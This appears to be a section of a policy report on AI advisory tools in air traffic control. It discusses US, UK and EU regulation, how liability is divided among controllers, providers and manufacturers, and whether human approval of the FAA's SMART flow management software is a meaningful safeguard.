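At the FAA, a separate office oversees the part of the agency that runs air traffic control. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing the agency's methods, not a set of rules. In it, the FAA distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. The difference matters for monitoring because earlier results are weaker evidence about a tool that keeps changing, as they are for retrained software. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, since the people who design and use it remain responsible.

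The FAA's parent department has a default policy for its own use of AI, "Use AI when appropriate", meaning that staff may use it as far as is practicable and lawful (DOT, 2026). The department also commits to "human-centered AI", but that commitment alone doesn't determine how long a controller should have to consider an advisory or what she should see before accepting it. For now, the clearest American instruction to controllers is the FAA order described earlier, under which they must evaluate predicted conflicts and find solutions themselves. That order would need revision before advisories could become routine.

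Britain kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 after leaving the EU, so its providers must also consider people when they assess a change. The government has asked regulators to apply general principles to AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. The Civil Aviation Authority has based its AI strategy on these principles. They let the regulator adapt its expectations to each tool but give manufacturers less certainty about what to build. For advisories, the principles on transparency and accountability have similar aims to EASA's guidance but lack its detailed objectives.

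### Controller, provider or manufacturer

The controller is responsible for the clearance but may not be the only one liable for an accident. IFATCA lists three kinds of liability in air traffic management. Fault liability depends on whether a person failed to take proper care. Organisational liability concerns how the provider arranged the work, including staffing and training. Design liability concerns defects in the equipment.

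The Überlingen collision shows that responsibility can extend beyond the controller to managers. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control provider of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. If a controller accepted a faulty advisory while covering two workstations alone, as the Überlingen controller was, a court could likewise ask why managers had allowed that staffing.

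The table lists some questions that an investigator or court might ask if separation were lost after the earlier advisory to turn aircraft B left.

| What happened | Controller | Provider | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepted a turn towards an aircraft visible on her radar | Did she have time to look? | How many advisories did it expect her to check? | Why did the software's test miss that aircraft? |
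| She accepted a turn based on an outdated wind forecast | Could she have known that the forecast was old? | Why did the update not reach the tool? | Why did the display not show the age of the forecast? |
| She rejected a sound advisory and her own solution failed | Was her solution reasonable at the time? | Had she had enough practice without the tool? | Did the display show why the advisory was sound? |
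| The tool showed no conflict and she missed it too | Was she still scanning the traffic? | Did it train her to expect such failures? | Did it state how often the tool misses conflicts? |

In most of these cases, more than one party contributed. The answers also depend on design decisions made years before the shift. If the manufacturer knew that the software often used old forecasts but did not display their age, it would be hard to argue that the controller should have caught the error.

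IFATCA expects automation to move some liability from the people who use equipment to the organisations that make or introduce it. A court would then focus less on whether a controller was careless and more on whether the tool was defective, which calls for different evidence. EU law is also moving in this direction. Under product liability rules that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software placed on the market after that date counts as a product. Injured people can claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving carelessness, though they generally still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

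An unsafe advisory doesn't necessarily mean the software is defective. If a controller forgot to enter a climb clearance, the software may have calculated correctly from the wrong data. The manufacturer could say that the provider knew about this limitation and promised to train its controllers. The provider could reply that forgotten entries are common and that a reasonable designer would have allowed for them. Although a contract can't improve the controller's check, it can settle which of them pays.

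It is harder to decide who answers for a bad advisory when nobody can show why the model produced it. Innaxis, describing a European project on digital assistants in aviation, expects that software that gives probabilities instead of certain answers will require new liability models. If a tool labels an advisory 99% reliable, a single failure wouldn't prove the label wrong, because about one in 100 such advisories would be expected to fail. Investigators would need the tool's record over many similar advisories, and a provider that hadn't kept this record would have trouble defending the tool or the controller.

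### Blamed for accepting, blamed for rejecting

Aviation partly addresses the fear of blame through a principle called just culture. The EU's regulation on reporting safety occurrences defines it as a culture in which front-line staff aren't punished for actions, omissions or decisions that match their experience and training. Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not protected. Just culture aims to encourage people to report mistakes so that others can learn from them, but it does not stop prosecutors from applying national criminal law.

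Advisories make that standard harder to apply. If a provider's course teaches controllers to look for a third aircraft before accepting a turn, a controller who doesn't look has departed from her training. But if the provider gives her more advisories than anyone could check, and everyone on her watch accepts them after a glance, her behaviour is normal for that control room. Punishing her would still leave the next controller with too many advisories to check. A provider could find out what is normal by examining how several controllers handle similar advisories, before an accident gives it a reason to defend itself.

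A controller can also be blamed for rejecting advice. After a loss of separation, investigators may find in the log that she rejected a sound advisory. Rejections may be common enough that this looks more damning than it is. Suppose a tool gives 200 advisories during eight hours of work and the controller rejects a quarter of them, as MUFASA's participants did with their own solutions. She would reject one about every ten minutes, so almost any incident would come soon after a rejection, whether or not the two were connected.

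Even a small administrative rule could push a controller towards accepting advisories. If she has to enter a reason for each rejection and this takes 20 seconds, 50 rejections would add almost 17 minutes of work to a shift, while acceptances would add none. The provider would learn why controllers reject advice, but controllers would be more tempted to accept it by reflex. The provider could avoid this bias by asking for reasons on a sample of both acceptances and rejections, after the traffic has passed.

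IFATCA's policy is that AI should only support the controller's decisions, not replace them. IFATCA also wants the controller's responsibility to fall as automation increases and her ability to intervene decreases. These two positions are consistent only if "ability to intervene" means more than having a way to reject an advisory. A controller who must approve every advisory formally has full control, but if she gets 15 seconds for a decision that needs 25, her practical control is much smaller. By IFATCA's reasoning, her responsibility should then be smaller too.

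Someone else would then have to take on the responsibility she no longer has. IFATCA calls for clear lines of accountability between controllers, providers and outside suppliers. It also says controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until liability is settled. This is a reasonable protection when the tool is an optional aid, but it protects controllers much less once managers have raised the sector's traffic limit on the assumption that everyone uses the tool. In the workload example, a controller who refused the tool after such an increase would spend 13 minutes of every half hour resolving conflicts, instead of eight.

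Controllers also want influence over a tool before it reaches them. IFATCA complains that developers often involve them only at the simulator or operational testing stage, when nobody is still asking whether the control room needs the tool. It wants controllers to help set the requirements, assess the risks, define the training and test the system. They are the most likely to know about unwritten expectations, such as a neighbouring sector wanting ten miles between aircraft. Their involvement would not guarantee a safe design, however, and a few representatives can't speak for every control room.

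Concern about liability extends beyond controllers. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports on an EASA survey in which aviation professionals named liability as a risk, alongside AI's performance limits, data protection and security. About two thirds of respondents had reservations about AI.

### What "a human decides" means for SMART

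The FAA's flow management software, SMART, has brought these questions into public debate, although it doesn't issue conflict resolution advisories. The FAA launched the $875 million system on 21 September 2026, starting with three airports around Washington. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reports that officials stressed it would not replace controllers. A few days earlier, Transport Secretary Sean Duffy had said that AI would give controllers information in "a slow roll into the airspace", according to Ryan's *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers* (2026).

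Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, which supplies SMART, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision" and that the traffic manager is the judge. If that is accurate, SMART cannot turn an aircraft by itself. A mistaken recommendation would have to get past a traffic manager, and controllers would still separate the resulting flights. This is a real safeguard, and it makes some of the public alarm misplaced. Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called SMART an "unproven AI air traffic control system" that lives depend on. His worry about the lack of a track record is fair, but he overstates the software's direct control over aircraft.

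The assurance doesn't show that traffic managers can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Buckendorf says the software uses more than 200 data sources to find the best path for every flight in the country. Nobody can repeat that calculation by hand. A manager can check some of a recommendation's effects, such as whether a route leads into a storm or a sector would exceed its limit, but only if the display shows them and she has time. The Spanish flow managers in TAPAS already trusted an algorithm that assigns delays without showing how, so human approval of flow management software can rest mostly on the software's past results.

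It also doesn't protect the controller who receives the traffic. Suppose a manager approves a recommendation that moves five flights around a storm and into a sector that already has 15. The number of pairs of aircraft that could conflict rises from 105 to 190. The controller didn't make the decision and may not know that software proposed it, but she has to resolve any conflicts it creates. If the forecast was wrong and the sector becomes overloaded, saying that "a human decided" identifies the manager but doesn't show whether the manager or the software should have seen the problem.

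To judge the assurance, outsiders would need to know how often managers change or reject SMART's recommendations, how long they take, and whether they catch faulty ones planted in simulations. They would also need to know how workload changes in the sectors that receive the extra flights. Neither officials nor the supplier gave such figures in these accounts.

The controllers' union, NATCA, said that it had not been involved in SMART's "design, testing, or implementation" and could not judge the effect on its members. The officials' promise of less stress for controllers therefore lacks the union's support, though the software may be safe and individual controllers may have tried it. On 1 October, KUNR still described the rollout as starting with a pilot project at the three Washington-area airports. The FAA could use the pilot to ask controllers in the surrounding sectors which recommendations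 made their traffic harder to handle, and change the software before more sectors depend on it.
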